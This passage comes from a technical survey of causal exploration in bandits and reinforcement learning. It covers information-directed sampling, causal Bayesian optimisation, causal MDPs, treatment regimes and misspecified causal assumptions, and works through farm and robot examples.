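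This limitation reduces reward only slightly here but can reduce it greatly in other problems. In a problem with 1,000 equally likely graphs, suppose each graph has its own best action, which earns 1 under that graph and 0 under every other. Another action earns 0 but reveals the graph. Thompson sampling tries the candidates one by one and fails about 500 times on average, whereas a learner that started with the revealing action would lose only one round's reward.

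### Paying for information with regret

Russo and Van Roy designed information-directed sampling (IDS) to choose such actions. For each action a, the learner computes two numbers from its current beliefs. Δ(a) is the expected regret of taking a in this round, and g(a) is the information gain about which action is best. The learner then chooses probabilities π for its actions that minimise

(Σ_a π(a)·Δ(a))² / Σ_a π(a)·g(a).

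The farmer's regret is how far she falls short of the average of 0.75 she would get if she knew the graph. Her uncertainty about the best action is one bit.

| Action | Expected regret | Information if weeds show after a full dose | Ratio | Information if only the harvest shows | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | 0.15 | 0 | Infinite | 0 | Infinite |
| Add the nutrient | 0.20 | 1 bit | 0.040 | 0.40 bits | 0.101 |
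| Lime the soil | 0.25 | 1 bit | 0.063 | 1 bit | 0.063 |

IDS adds the nutrient when one trial is enough to identify the causal graph, and limes the soil otherwise. Randomizing between actions would not lower the information ratio in either case. These choices match the exact Bayesian solution for any horizon of two or more seasons. With one season left they are wrong, because information gained then cannot improve a later choice, but IDS still makes them because its rule does not depend on the horizon. Russo and Van Roy intend IDS for long horizons.

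The square in the formula makes a regret bound possible. If the ratio never exceeds C, the regret in a round is at most √(C·g), where g is the information gained in that round. The total information gained cannot exceed H, the learner's initial entropy about the best action. Given that limit, the sum of the square roots is largest when the learner gains the same amount of information in every round, so the total regret over T rounds is at most √(C·H·T).

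For success-or-failure rewards and K actions, C is at most K/2 if entropy is measured in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). For the farmer, this gives a bound of about 10 after 100 seasons. Her actual expected regret from liming once is 0.25, so the bound is very loose here.

An older method, the knowledge gradient, values an observation by how much it would improve the next greedy choice. Suppose liming is impossible, only the harvest is visible, and the farmer gives the harmless graph a probability of 20%. One good harvest after a full dose would raise this to 53% and give the nutrient an expected reward of 0.57, which is still below 0.6. A single trial therefore cannot change her choice, and the knowledge gradient gives it no value. Two good harvests would change her choice, but she never runs the first trial. Russo and Van Roy prove that IDS converges to the best action, whereas the knowledge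 gradient may choose a worse one in every round.

However, IDS also looks only one observation ahead. If the best action depended on a question that only two measurements together could answer, like the soil scientist's question about acidity and nitrogen, IDS would give each measurement an information gain of zero.

### The version for causal bandits

In *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits*, Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi combine IDS with a causal model. The learner knows the causal graph but not how each variable responds to its parents. They also assume that there are no hidden common causes and that the reward is 0 or 1. The learner keeps a separate belief about each variable for each configuration of its parents and updates these beliefs by counting, so data from one action also helps it learn about other actions that leave the same mechanisms in place.

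In their experiments, the learner draws 1,000 complete models from its beliefs in each round and uses them to estimate each action's regret and information gain. It then looks for the mix of actions with the lowest ratio. Russo and Van Roy proved that there is always a best mix with at most two actions, so the learner only has to check pairs.

With exact calculation, the expected regret is at most √(K·H·T/2), and causal Thompson sampling has the same bound. The factor K cannot be removed in general, because if the reward has a single parent with K possible values and unrelated effects, the problem is an ordinary bandit and the graph adds nothing. The causal model can lower H, but perhaps not by much. In an example with three actions and uniform initial beliefs about every mechanism, doing nothing is best in only 8% of the possible models, which reduces the bound by 8.7%.

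The bound for the sampled version is much weaker. With 1,000 samples, the guaranteed margin of error on an action's information gain is 1.39 with three actions and 3.82 with nine. A success-or-failure reward can carry at most 0.69 units of information, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful in the paper's experiments, as Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi acknowledge.

The experiments covered three simulated tasks with three, four and nine actions, with 500 runs per task of up to 5,000 rounds each. IDS had lower average regret than causal Thompson sampling, and both did better than UCB, standard Thompson sampling and a causal method based on Lee and Bareinboim's. But each task used the same causal model in all 500 runs, so the narrow confidence intervals reflect only chance variation between runs on that model, and the ranking might not hold for others.

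### Choosing how much: causal Bayesian optimisation

The farmer has so far chosen from a short list of actions. In practice she must also decide how much water or fertiliser to use, and a list cannot cover every amount. Bayesian optimisation handles such problems with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. After a few trials, the Gaussian process gives a best guess and a margin of uncertainty for every amount, including untried ones.

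Aglietti, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Bayesian Optimization*, use a known causal graph to improve this in three ways.

1. The learner considers only minimal intervention sets or possibly optimal ones (POMISs), and keeps a separate curve for each set.
2. It uses passive records to draw a first guess of each curve, adjusting for common causes where the graph allows. It adds uncertainty where the records are thin.
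3. It picks the set and the amounts with the highest expected improvement per unit of cost, where improvement means the amount by which the result would beat the best one so far.

Expected improvement has the same limitation as Thompson sampling. Adding the nutrient has an expected improvement of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 over the usual treatment. Liming has an expected improvement of zero, because its 0.5 is always below the usual treatment's 0.6.

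The learner must also decide when to stop experimenting for a round and collect more passive data, which would improve its first guesses. Aglietti and colleagues let it observe with probability

ε = (share of the possible settings that the records cover) × (N/N_max),

where N is the number of records it has and N_max the most it is willing to collect. If the farmer's records cover 40% of the settings and she has 100 of a possible 200, she observes with probability 0.2. The idea is that passive data are most useful when they cover much of the range, and that a learner has to intervene to find out about the rest.

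But with 150 records covering the same range, the probability rises to 0.3, even though another record is now worth less than before. The rule also leaves out the cost of observing. Aglietti and colleagues mention alternatives, such as observing more at the start and less later. In *Optimal Observation-Intervention Trade-Off in Optimisation Problems with Causal Structure* (2023), the learner instead calculates before each intervention whether collecting passive data first would be more cost-effective, looking several steps ahead and including the cost of observing. It also finds the smallest set of variables it has to observe to estimate the intervention's effect.

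In simulations, causal Bayesian optimisation outperformed standard Bayesian optimisation, which sets every variable at once. In a chain where X affects Z and Z affects the outcome, it reached the optimum at about half the cost, because it had to set only one variable. In a larger example, the standard method could not reach the optimum, because two variables had to take values outside the range in which the learner could set them directly. Setting one upstream variable pushed them to those values. Intervening further upstream can therefore help even without hidden common causes. Two more tests used simulators based on real systems, a coral reef near Bermuda and a set of patients taking aspirin and statins.

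Keeping a separate curve for each intervention set wastes data. If X affects the reward only through M, the effect of X is the strength of the arrow from X to M times the strength of the arrow from M to the reward. The second strength is also the effect of M, so an experiment on M should improve the estimate for X. *Transferring Information Across Interventions in Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Javidian, 2026) links the curves through such shared arrows. In linear models with normal noise, the total information the learner can gain then grows at most in proportion to log T times the number of shared quantities, however many interventions there are. The method helped most when the learner could not set the reward's parents directly and had little experimental data.

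### Learning the graph and the optimum together

All of these continuous methods assume that the learner knows the graph. *Causal Entropy Optimization* (Branchini, Dhir and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption. Its learner, CEO, starts with a list of equally probable candidate graphs and updates their probabilities after every experiment. It predicts the result of an intervention by averaging over the graphs. Its uncertainty combines how unsure it would be under each graph with how much the graphs' predictions differ. The graphs predict 0.9 and 0.2 for the farmer's nutrient, so she remains uncertain even if she knows exactly what each graph implies.

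CEO then chooses the intervention that gives the most information per unit of cost about the graph and the best achievable outcome jointly. In the tests, the cost was the number of variables that the learner set. Reward lost during the search does not count, so CEO is a method for achieving low simple regret. It would have the farmer apply a full dose of lime, even if that killed the crop, if the harvest after a full dose were the only source of the information.

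Branchini and colleagues compared CEO with causal Bayesian optimisation (CBO), running CBO with the true graph and with wrong ones. The GAP score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method gets closer to the optimum in fewer trials. The table shows averages over 12 runs, with standard errors of 0.03 to 0.07.

| Method | Three-variable chain | Healthcare | Epidemiology | Larger epidemiology graph |
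|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO, graph unknown | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| CBO, true graph | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| CBO, wrong graphs | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

CEO beat CBO in three of the four problems even when CBO had the true graph, so learning the graph cannot explain CEO's advantage. Branchini and colleagues attribute the epidemiology result to CBO's use of expected improvement, which is too greedy when the data are noisy and the curves have several peaks. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of allowing for an unknown graph with the effect of a better rule for choosing experiments. In the healthcare and epidemiology problems, the starting data and at most a couple of interventions were enough to identify the graph. Only the chain really tested whether a learner can pursue both goals at once.

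On the chain, CEO also did much better than a learner that began optimising only once one graph had a probability above 90%. One wrong graph fitted the data almost as well as the true one, so this learner kept experimenting to identify the graph and never solved the optimisation problem. A stopping rule with a fixed budget would have avoided the worst of this. Still, the example shows that a learner can use all its experiments on a distinction it may not need. Another wrong graph in the same test implied exactly the same effect of Z on the outcome as the true graph, so telling those two apart would not have helped.

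### Information about what?

These methods measure information about different things, and this difference can reverse their decisions. Suppose the farmer has another option, draining a ditch (W), which also leaves her with a 0.5 chance of a good harvest. Draining would settle three unrelated yes-or-no questions about which insects affect which. Each answer provides one bit of information, but none matters for the crop. As before, she observes only the harvest after a full dose of the nutrient.

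| Information about | Add the nutrient | Lime the soil | Drain the ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole graph | 0.40 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| The graph and the best outcome jointly (CEO) | 0.40 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| The best action, from everything she sees (IDS) | 0.40 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| The best action, from the harvest alone | 0.40 bits | 0 | 0 |

A learner designed to learn the whole graph drains the ditch, and CEO does the same if the costs are equal. CEO's formula does not guarantee that it learns the graph only as far as this helps optimisation, although Branchini and colleagues write that it does. The joint information is the information about the best outcome plus what the experiment adds about the graph once the best outcome is known. The second part rewards the learner for settling questions about insects even if the answers don't help it find the best outcome.

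Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi use the measure in the last row. Their learner updates its beliefs on every variable it sees, but it scores an action only by what it expects to learn from the reward. Liming produces the same harvest under both graphs, so it would score zero, and the learner would lose the main advantage that IDS has over Thompson sampling. Their learner already knows the graph, so it would not face this exact choice, but it could still undervalue an action that reveals the strength of an effect through some variable other than the reward. Russo and Van Roy's original definition avoids this problem by counting the whole observation.

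### Priors and computation

Even with the right measure, the value of information depends on the learner's initial beliefs. Let p be the probability the farmer gives to the harmless graph. Liming loses her 0.1 in the first season and gains 0.3p in each later one, so it is worthwhile once the horizon exceeds 1 + 1/(3p). She needs two seasons at even odds, 35 if p is 1%, and 335 if p is 0.1%. If she has ruled the harmless graph out, liming isn't worthwhile at any horizon, so she never collects the evidence that would correct her belief.

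The prior affects IDS in a similar way. At p = 1%, IDS chooses randomly between the usual treatment and liming, with a 3% chance of liming each season. The average wait before liming is about 33 seasons, close to the break-even horizon, although IDS does not take the horizon into account.

A uniform prior over graphs isn't neutral either. Giving equal probability to the 25 possible graphs on three variables implies a 64% chance that any two of them are directly linked. Someone who expects most variables to be unrelated needs a different prior. Ortega and Braun object that the exact solution commits the learner to a complete plan before it has any evidence that its prior is adequate.

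Computation limits all of these methods. CEO updates the probability of every graph on its list, which is practical for a handful of hypotheses but not for all the graphs on ten variables. Branchini and colleagues suggest sampling graphs instead, as ABCD does. They report that approximating the information gain takes considerable computation even for short lists. IDS has a similar problem with actions, because it checks pairs of them in every round. In the earlier example with ten parents and hidden common causes, the graph left 59,049 arms, which make 1.7 billion pairs.

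It is also unclear how much the extra calculation helps in practice. *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Huang, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own benchmark, compared seven causal methods with one ordinary Bayesian optimiser on thirteen simulated problems, with three budgets. No method was consistently best, and the ordinary optimiser was competitive in several settings, even though most of the causal methods had the correct graph. The rankings changed substantially when those methods lacked the correct graph.

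## Learners that act over many steps

In every problem so far, the learner could run any available experiment in any round. If the farmer did not lime her soil this season, she could do it just as easily in the next. In many tasks, however, an action changes which actions are possible later, and a learner may have to take many steps before it can run an experiment.

The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the learner sees a state s, takes an action a and gets a reward with mean R(s, a). The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends on the current state and action but not on anything earlier. If n steps remain, the most reward the learner can expect from state s is

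V_n(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a)·V_{n−1}(s′) }.

A learner that knows R and P can solve this by working backwards from the last step, as the Bayesian farmer did with her beliefs. A reinforcement learner usually knows neither, so it has to explore.

### A switch that takes ten steps to reach

Suppose a farm robot receives a reward of 1 per step for weeding a bed. A switch ten steps away might start a pump, which would water the bed and raise the reward to 1.5 per step, or it might do nothing. The robot assigns equal probability to the two possibilities.

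To find out, the robot has to walk ten steps, flip the switch and walk ten steps back, which loses it 21 rewards. The test then gains it an average of 0.25 per step, so it needs more than 84 steps after its return to come out ahead, or a total horizon of more than 105 steps. If it could flip the switch from the bed in a single step, a horizon of more than five steps would be enough.

Occasional random actions work tolerably well in a bandit but are almost useless here. Suppose the robot takes the best action it knows in 90% of steps and otherwise moves at random, either towards the switch or back towards the bed. Whenever it strays, it soon turns back, because weeding is the only source of reward it knows, so it would take about seven trillion steps on average to reach the switch. A robot that always moved at random would take 110 steps on average but would do hardly any weeding.

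The result of the experiment also arrives late. Flipping the switch earns no reward in itself, and the robot can't see whether the bed is wet until it gets back. If it also opened a gate on the way, it would not know whether the switch or the gate had brought the water.

The robot can't set the moisture of the bed directly either. It controls only its own movements and the switch, which makes it harder to test how one state variable affects another. But the robot chooses its actions from what it sees, so no hidden cause can influence both its choice and the result, as drunkenness did in the casino. The order of events also determines which way the arrows point, because the pump's current state can affect the moisture later but not the reverse. If there are no hidden common causes and no variable affects another within the same step, the learner only has to find out which arrows exist.

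### What a known causal model saves

UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration) extends UCB to MDPs. It adds a bonus to the value of each combination of state and action it has rarely tried, and gives untried combinations the highest possible value. It then plans backwards from the last step, so the bonus on the switch also raises the value of every step on the way there. The robot would therefore plan a route to the switch and walk there.

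Suppose the learner acts for T steps in total, divided into episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. For large T, the best version of UCBVI has regret of at most order √(HSAT), up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can guarantee better. This guarantee is poor if there are many possible interventions. A company that sends marketing emails, for instance, may have to choose among thousands of combinations of features.

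*Causal Markov Decision Processes* (Lu, Meisami and Tewari, 2021) presents C-UCBVI, an algorithm that reduces the problem as C-UCB did for bandits. In an email campaign, for example, the emails affect sales and customer loyalty only through a few key variables, such as interest in the product.

1. For each state s and configuration z of the key variables, it estimates how often each next state follows.
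2. Working backwards from the last step, it computes q(s, z), which is the reward plus the expected value of the next state plus a bonus that shrinks as the pair occurs more often.
3. It scores each action by Q(s, a) = Σ_z P(z | s, a)·q(s, z) and takes the action with the highest score.

If the key variables have Z configurations, C-UCBVI's regret is at most of order HS√(ZT), which does not depend on the number of actions, A. This bound is lower than the √(HSAT) of standard algorithms only if HSZ is less than A. That is a stricter condition than the one given by Lu and colleagues, who conclude that C-UCBVI outperforms standard algorithms whenever Z is no larger than A. With ten steps per episode, 20 states and eight configurations, there would have to be more than 1,600 actions. Seven email features with three options each would give 2,187.

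C-UCBVI did better in simulations than this comparison suggests. In one test with at most 64 actions, it had lower regret than UCBVI, although HSZ was at least 160. When Lu and colleagues increased the number of actions from 27 to 343 in another test, C-UCBVI's regret after 5,000 episodes barely changed, while UCBVI's grew.

A second version also uses structure in the state. If the state consists of m components, and each depends on only a few others, the regret is at most of order

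H·Σ_i √(S_i·S[I_i]·Z·T),

where S_i is the number of values of component i, and S[I_i] is the number of configurations of the components that affect it. With ten binary components, each affected by itself and one other, the sum of the √(S_i·S[I_i]) terms is about 28. The first version would have a factor of S = 1,024 instead.

Both versions must be given P(z | s, a), the effect of every action on the key variables in every state. C-UCB needed these effects for only a single situation. Lu and colleagues leave the problem of learning these effects and the task together to future work.

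### Treating patients in stages

A dynamic treatment regime is a sequence of rules for what a doctor should do at each stage of an illness, given the patient's history so far. The treatment problem may not fit an MDP with a simple state. For example, a first course of chemotherapy may affect remission years later through an unknown mechanism, so the doctor may have to consider the whole history.

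Let T now be the number of patients, and D the number of possible combinations of treatments and test results. Zhang and Bareinboim (2020), in *Designing Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, state that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(D·T) on some problem. Their earlier algorithm, from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2019), comes close to this limit without using a causal graph. With three stages, and a ten-valued test and a choice of three drugs at each, D is 30³ = 27,000. If we ignore constants, a regret guarantee of this order is of little use until the learner has treated tens of thousands of patients.

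A causal graph can simplify the problem by showing that some decisions do not matter. In one example, the first treatment and a test result affect the outcome only by influencing which second treatment doctors would normally choose. A learner that chooses the second treatment itself can ignore both. If all the variables are binary, it then has two policies to compare instead of 32.

The graph also divides what remains into smaller pieces, each of which the learner can estimate separately. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is then at most of order

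Σ_k √(D_k·T),

where D_k counts only the combinations that matter for the kth test result. If each result in the three-stage problem depends only on the result and treatment just before it, and no hidden causes link them, no D_k exceeds 10 × 3 × 10 = 300.

### Narrowing the search with old records

Hospitals often have many records of past treatment, but hidden causes may have affected both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. These records may not determine a treatment's effect, but they can limit what it could be. Suppose two clinics treat similar patients and differ only in how often they prescribe a drug.

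| Clinic | Received the drug | Received the drug and recovered | Possible recovery rate if everyone received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 70% to 80% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 20% to 90% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 60% | 45% | 45% to 85% |

At clinic A, 10% of patients did not receive the drug. If they had, anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered, so the recovery rate with everyone treated is between 70% and 80%. This rate must be the same at both clinics if the choice of clinic affects recovery only through the drug, so the same range applies to both. It is much narrower than the range from the pooled records. Zhang and Bareinboim derive such bounds for each stage of treatment and tighten them using the independence relations in the graph.

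Their learner considers only models that fit both its own experiments and these bounds. One version follows the policy that is best under the most favourable of these models. Another uses Thompson sampling, and redraws any model that violates the bounds. Let C_k be the width of the bounds on the kth piece, measured as the largest total gap between the upper and lower limits on its probabilities. The kth term in the regret bound then becomes

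min{ C_k·T, 17·√(D_k·T·log(nT/δ)) },

where n is the number of test results and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. If the records determine a piece exactly, C_k is zero and the learner doesn't need to explore it. Otherwise the records improve the guarantee mainly in the early rounds, because C_k·T eventually overtakes a term that grows only with √T.

Zhang and Bareinboim tested this on a simulated lung cancer problem, in which a doctor sees a scan, may order a further test and then chooses surgery or radiotherapy. They averaged results over 100 runs of 5,500 patients each. With the graph and the bounds, the optimistic learner found the best policy almost immediately, while the 2019 algorithm with its own bounds took about 4,000 patients. Learners with the graph but no records also converged faster than the 2019 algorithm. The records helped this much under generous conditions. There were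 two million of them, which left very little sampling error in the bounds, and the learner had the correct graph.

Bareinboim and colleagues call this combination of old records and new experiments causal offline-to-online learning. It is still not fully settled how to combine the bounds for separate stages into one for a whole regime. Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, point out that Zhang and Bareinboim do not show that their stage-by-stage bounds give the narrowest possible range for a regime. They solve this problem when each hidden factor, such as a brief flare of symptoms, acts within only one stage. Their model does not cover hidden factors that affect every stage, such as chronic frailty.

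Their method works backwards. Suppose a regime leads to an eventual success rate of 0.8 to 0.9 for patients who improve in the first stage, and 0.3 to 0.5 for those who don't. If the chance of improving is between 0.7 and 0.8, the lowest overall rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the highest is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Alvarez and Ferrando prove that when they build the ranges for each stage from the records in this way, each extreme is the true rate under some model that fits the records, so no analysis of the same records could narrow the range without further assumptions.

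How a learner should use such a range depends on whether it can still experiment. Suppose a second regime has a success rate between 0.70 and 0.75. Alvarez and Ferrando choose the regime with the highest minimum success rate, which is the second. Zhang and Bareinboim's optimistic learner would try the first, because its success rate might be as high as 0.82, and could switch after seeing the results.

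### Alternating between the task and the graph

These methods start with a graph, but a learner without one can alternate between learning the graph and using it. Méndez-Molina, Morales and Sucar test this in *Causal Discovery and Reinforcement Learning* on a robot that must fetch coffee from a shop and deliver it to an office, staying dry if possible. Six binary variables describe the state, such as whether it is raining and whether the robot has an umbrella. The robot can change location, take an umbrella, buy coffee or deliver it. Buying works only in the shop, so the robot has to go there before it can learn what buying does.

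The baseline is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from each action in each state, and adjusts it after every step. The causal version adds a loop:

1. Run Q-learning for 30 episodes, and record the state before and after each action, along with the reward.
2. Use these records to fit a causal graph for each of the four actions.
3. For the next 30 episodes, use the graphs to estimate each action's chance of an immediate positive reward. If the highest chance exceeds 0.7, take that action, and otherwise follow Q-learning.
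4. Repeat.

Méndez-Molina and colleagues ran ten trials of 600 episodes with each of several exploration rates.

| Share of random actions | Causal graphs | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | All correct by episode 200 | High only while using the graphs; never learned the best policy |
| Always 10% | Wrong | Fell whenever the robot used the graphs |
| From 90%, falling fast or at a medium rate | All correct | Learned the best policy in fewer episodes than Q-learning |
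| From 90%, falling slowly | Correct sooner | Had not settled by episode 600 |

When the robot explored too little, the causal graph made it worse at its task, because it acted on wrong predictions as if they were reliable. Too much exploration let the robot learn how its environment worked, but it kept acting at random.

The task also suits this method well because the robot gets a small reward for each stage of the errand, including reaching the shop, so a rule based on immediate reward can guide it all the way. If only delivering the coffee earned a reward, the rule would give the robot no reason to go to the shop. Méndez-Molina and colleagues mention planning sequences of actions as future work.

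*Learning by Doing* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar loop, with four steps, on a much larger problem. Its simulated communications network has 50 devices and 18 types of alarm. One fault can set off a chain of others, and the learner must clear all the alarms quickly. The learner has 900 possible actions, each targeting one type of alarm on one device.

1. Leave out of the graph any alarm that is not currently active, and allow only actions on the few alarms that come first in the remaining causal order.
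2. Choose among these actions with a neural network, and record what changes.
3. After a set number of steps, estimate for each pair of alarms whether acting on one changed the other, and arrange them in causal order.
4. Delete arrows that add too little to the fit, retrain the network and repeat.

Cai and colleagues added this loop to three standard algorithms (PPO, D3QN and DQN) and compared each with its ordinary version over four random seeds. The F1 score of a graph initially learned from 2,000 passive observations rose from 0.64 to about 0.84, and that of a random initial graph rose from 0.19 to almost the same level. The causal versions also earned more reward and needed fewer steps to clear the alarms, though these results are shown only as curves.

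The learner's actions clearly improved the graph, but it is less clear how much the graph helped the learner choose better actions. The first step of the loop rules out every action on an inactive alarm, which might remove most of the 900 options without any causal knowledge. That step also builds in the advice to fix root causes first. The ordinary algorithms had neither advantage, so a fairer baseline would at least ignore inactive alarms.

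Cai and colleagues also bound the reward a learner loses through errors in its graph, but the bound is too loose to be informative. It is at least R_max/(1 − γ)² whenever the learned graph and the true one have at least one permitted action in common, where R_max is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor applied at each later step. With γ = 0.9, this is 100·R_max, but if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, the total discounted rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 20·R_max.

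Their learner also avoids the problem of the distant switch. It can act on any alarm at any time, so every experiment is one step away.

### A bonus for changing the causal graph

A learner can instead treat causal discovery as a reward in itself. In *Incentivizing Exploration With Causal Curiosity as Intrinsic Motivation*, Aoun Durand, Joffily and Khamassi (2024) give a learner a bonus whenever new data change its causal graph. The learner keeps separate values for the task reward (Q) and the bonus (I).

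1. Take the action with the highest Q + βI, apart from occasional random actions.
2. Add the result to the data, and run the PC algorithm to get a new graph.
3. Set the bonus to the distance between the old graph and the new one, based on the number of links that differ.
4. Update Q with the task reward and I with the bonus.
5. Reduce β, so that the task gradually takes over.

Both updates also include the value of the next state. Once the robot had flipped its switch and changed its graph, the steps that led there would become more attractive. But I starts at zero everywhere, so the robot would have no incentive to reach the switch the first time. UCBVI avoids this problem by starting with high value estimates for untried actions.

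Aoun Durand and colleagues compared their causal learner with Q-learning and random play at blackjack, using ten random seeds. The mean reward per game was about −0.14 for the causal learner, −0.16 for Q-learning and −0.40 for random play. They describe the gain over Q-learning as 2.19%, but this appears to be the absolute difference in mean reward, about 0.02, not a relative improvement. The causal learner outperformed Q-learning mainly early in training, and the two ended up at similar levels.

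This comparison does not include a learner that receives some other curiosity bonus, so it cannot show that the causal graph was responsible. Any bonus that made the learner try more actions early on might have had the same effect.

The second test used three variables with linear effects, which the learner could set to +1 or −1. The changes from one graph to the next became smaller over time, and Aoun Durand and colleagues take this as a sign that the learner had found the causal structure. But they measured the distance between successive graphs, not their distance to the true graph, and a graph can stop changing while it is still wrong. The bonus also rewards changes whether or not they make the graph more accurate. With little data, the PC algorithm may add an arrow by chance and remove it a few steps later, and the learner receives a bonus both times. Information gain avoids this because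 it counts only an expected fall in uncertainty. Aoun Durand and colleagues suggest a measure of this kind for future work.

### Exploring before there is a task

In reward-free exploration, the learner first explores without a task and builds a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Someone then specifies a reward, and the learner uses the model to find a policy without exploring further. The learner does not have to give up reward to gain information while it explores, but it does not know which parts of the environment will matter later. The theorem of Richens and Everitt implies that the learner needs a causal model if it must also cope with changes to the environment.

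Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Efficiency in Task-Agnostic Exploration through Causal Knowledge*, learn the causal graph and the world model together.

1. Predict the next state, take an action and compare the prediction with the result.
2. Compute a bonus from the size of the prediction error and from how much training has reduced the model's error on a separate test set.
3. At regular intervals, select the most informative recent data, and use independence tests to decide which variables affect which at the next step.
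4. Retrain the world model so that it predicts each variable only from its causes in the graph.
5. Train the exploration policy to earn larger bonuses, and repeat.

The first part of the bonus rewards large prediction errors, so a learner could watch coin tosses forever, because it would never learn to predict the results. The second part does not reward this, because watching the coin does not improve the model's accuracy on the test set.

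For linear models, Yang and colleagues also state a theorem that if a share δ of the possible arrows exist, then after k training steps the causal model's excess error is at most δ^k times that of a model without the graph. With δ = 0.2, the excess error would be over 3,000 times smaller after five steps. The bound can't hold in general. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the data contain no noise, and all weights start at zero, then training never changes the weights on irrelevant inputs, so both models have the same error at every step.

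A more plausible advantage is that the causal model needs less data. In linear regression with noisy data, the error from estimating the weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. A model that correctly uses only five of 100 inputs therefore needs about a twentieth as much data as one that uses all 100 to reach the same accuracy.

In simulations with randomly generated sparse graphs, Yang and colleagues' learner reached lower prediction errors with less data than five other methods. It also had lower errors on a set of simulated robots, the largest of which had hundreds of state and action variables. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that sparse graphs favour their method.

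### Causal structure, exploration or better prediction

The most useful comparison comes from a simulated traffic junction, where each learner explored and built a world model, then used the model to learn how to control the lights. Two of the other methods each lack one part of the full method. Curiosity collects surprising data but uses no causal structure, while ASR builds causal structure into its model but collects data at random.

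| World model | Data chosen for exploration | Random data |
|---|---|---|
| With causal structure | −1.37 (full method) | −1.69 (ASR) |
| Without causal structure | −3.51 (Curiosity) | Not tested |

A policy trained directly in the simulator scored −1.01. The full method beat Curiosity by 2.14 but ASR by only 0.32, which suggests that structure mattered more here than the choice of data. However, the methods differ in other ways, including how ASR learns its graph, and the results have no error bars. One causal method, CID, scored −4.36, worse than Curiosity. It looks only for the effects of actions and collects data at random.

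Even the large gain from structure may have little to do with causation. In these tests, every variable is observed and every causal arrow runs forward in time. A variable's causes are then also the smallest set of inputs that predicts it as well as possible, so a method that only discarded useless inputs could find the same set without modeling causation.

The two would differ if a hidden cause affected several variables. Suppose the farm robot could not see the pump, but noticed that a puddle always formed by the path shortly before the bed became wet. The puddle would help the robot predict moisture, but making a puddle would not water the bed. Yang and colleagues, like Cai and colleagues, assume there are no such hidden causes.

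People had also chosen the variables in advance, such as the robot's umbrella, the type of each alarm and the queue in each lane. This removes much of the difficulty. A learner with only a camera would have to find out that the image contains a switch before it could learn what the switch does.

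## When the causal assumptions are wrong

Most of the methods so far rely on assumptions that a person supplies, such as the list of variables, the causal graph or the form of the equations. Misspecification means that the learner relies on such an assumption when it is false, which is different from being uncertain about the graph.

Consider the farmer whose records contain only moisture and yield. If clouds play no part, rain covers succeed 56% of the time and irrigation 54%. If clouds do play a part, the figures are 40% and 70%. Suppose they do, but the farmer thinks this is only 5% likely, so she starts with rain covers. Her harvests are worse than expected, and after about five seasons on average, she has raised the probability to just over 6%, at which point irrigation looks better. A farmer who has ruled clouds out starts with a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. If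 she treats the 56% as settled, she will put every poor harvest down to bad luck.

An uncertain learner therefore keeps testing its assumptions, while a misspecified one has stopped looking.

### One variable that carries the whole effect

C-UCB, the algorithm that scores causes instead of arms, assumes that actions affect the reward only through the variables it observes after acting. Bilodeau, Wang and Roy (2022) study what happens when this is false in *Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits*. They call a problem "conditionally benign" if the reward has the same distribution for given values of the observed variables, whichever action produced them. In such a problem, the learner can pool rewards from different actions.

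Whether this holds depends on the graph. In the four graphs below, an action affects soil moisture, and moisture affects yield.

| What else is in the graph | Example | Can the learner pool rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Sprinklers affect the crop only by wetting the soil | Yes |
| An arrow from the action to yield | Mulch also keeps weeds down | Not in general |
| A hidden common cause of the action and yield | A farm hand opens the irrigation valve on plots with poor soil | Only if the learner sets the valve itself in every round |
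| A hidden common cause of moisture and yield | Clouds wet the soil and cool the crop | Not in general |

In the third graph, the learner can remove the problem by setting the valve itself, because the valve then no longer depends on the farm hand's judgement. Acting does not remove the problem in the fourth graph. A drained field is wet mainly in cloudy seasons, while sprinklers keep the soil wet in any weather. Wet soil therefore coincides with colder weather under drainage than under sprinklers, and the harvests differ.

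### How C-UCB gets stuck

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that C-UCB's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, even if it is given the exact effect of each action on the observed variable. Their example uses two actions, which could be mulch and sprinklers. Mulch keeps weeds down when the soil is wet, but in dry seasons it stops light rain from reaching the roots.

| Action | Chance of wet soil | Good harvests if wet | Good harvests if dry | True success rate | C-UCB's eventual estimate |
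|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulch | 6/8 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.667 | 0.583 |
| Sprinklers | 7/8 | 4/6 | 2/6 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

C-UCB keeps one average for wet soil and one for dry soil. The wet average tends to lie between 4/6 and 5/6, and the dry average between 1/6 and 2/6, whatever mixture of actions C-UCB has tried. Wet soil therefore always has the higher average, and sprinklers produce it more often, so C-UCB mostly chooses sprinklers. The averages then settle at 4/6 and 2/6, which imply a success rate of only 58% for mulch.

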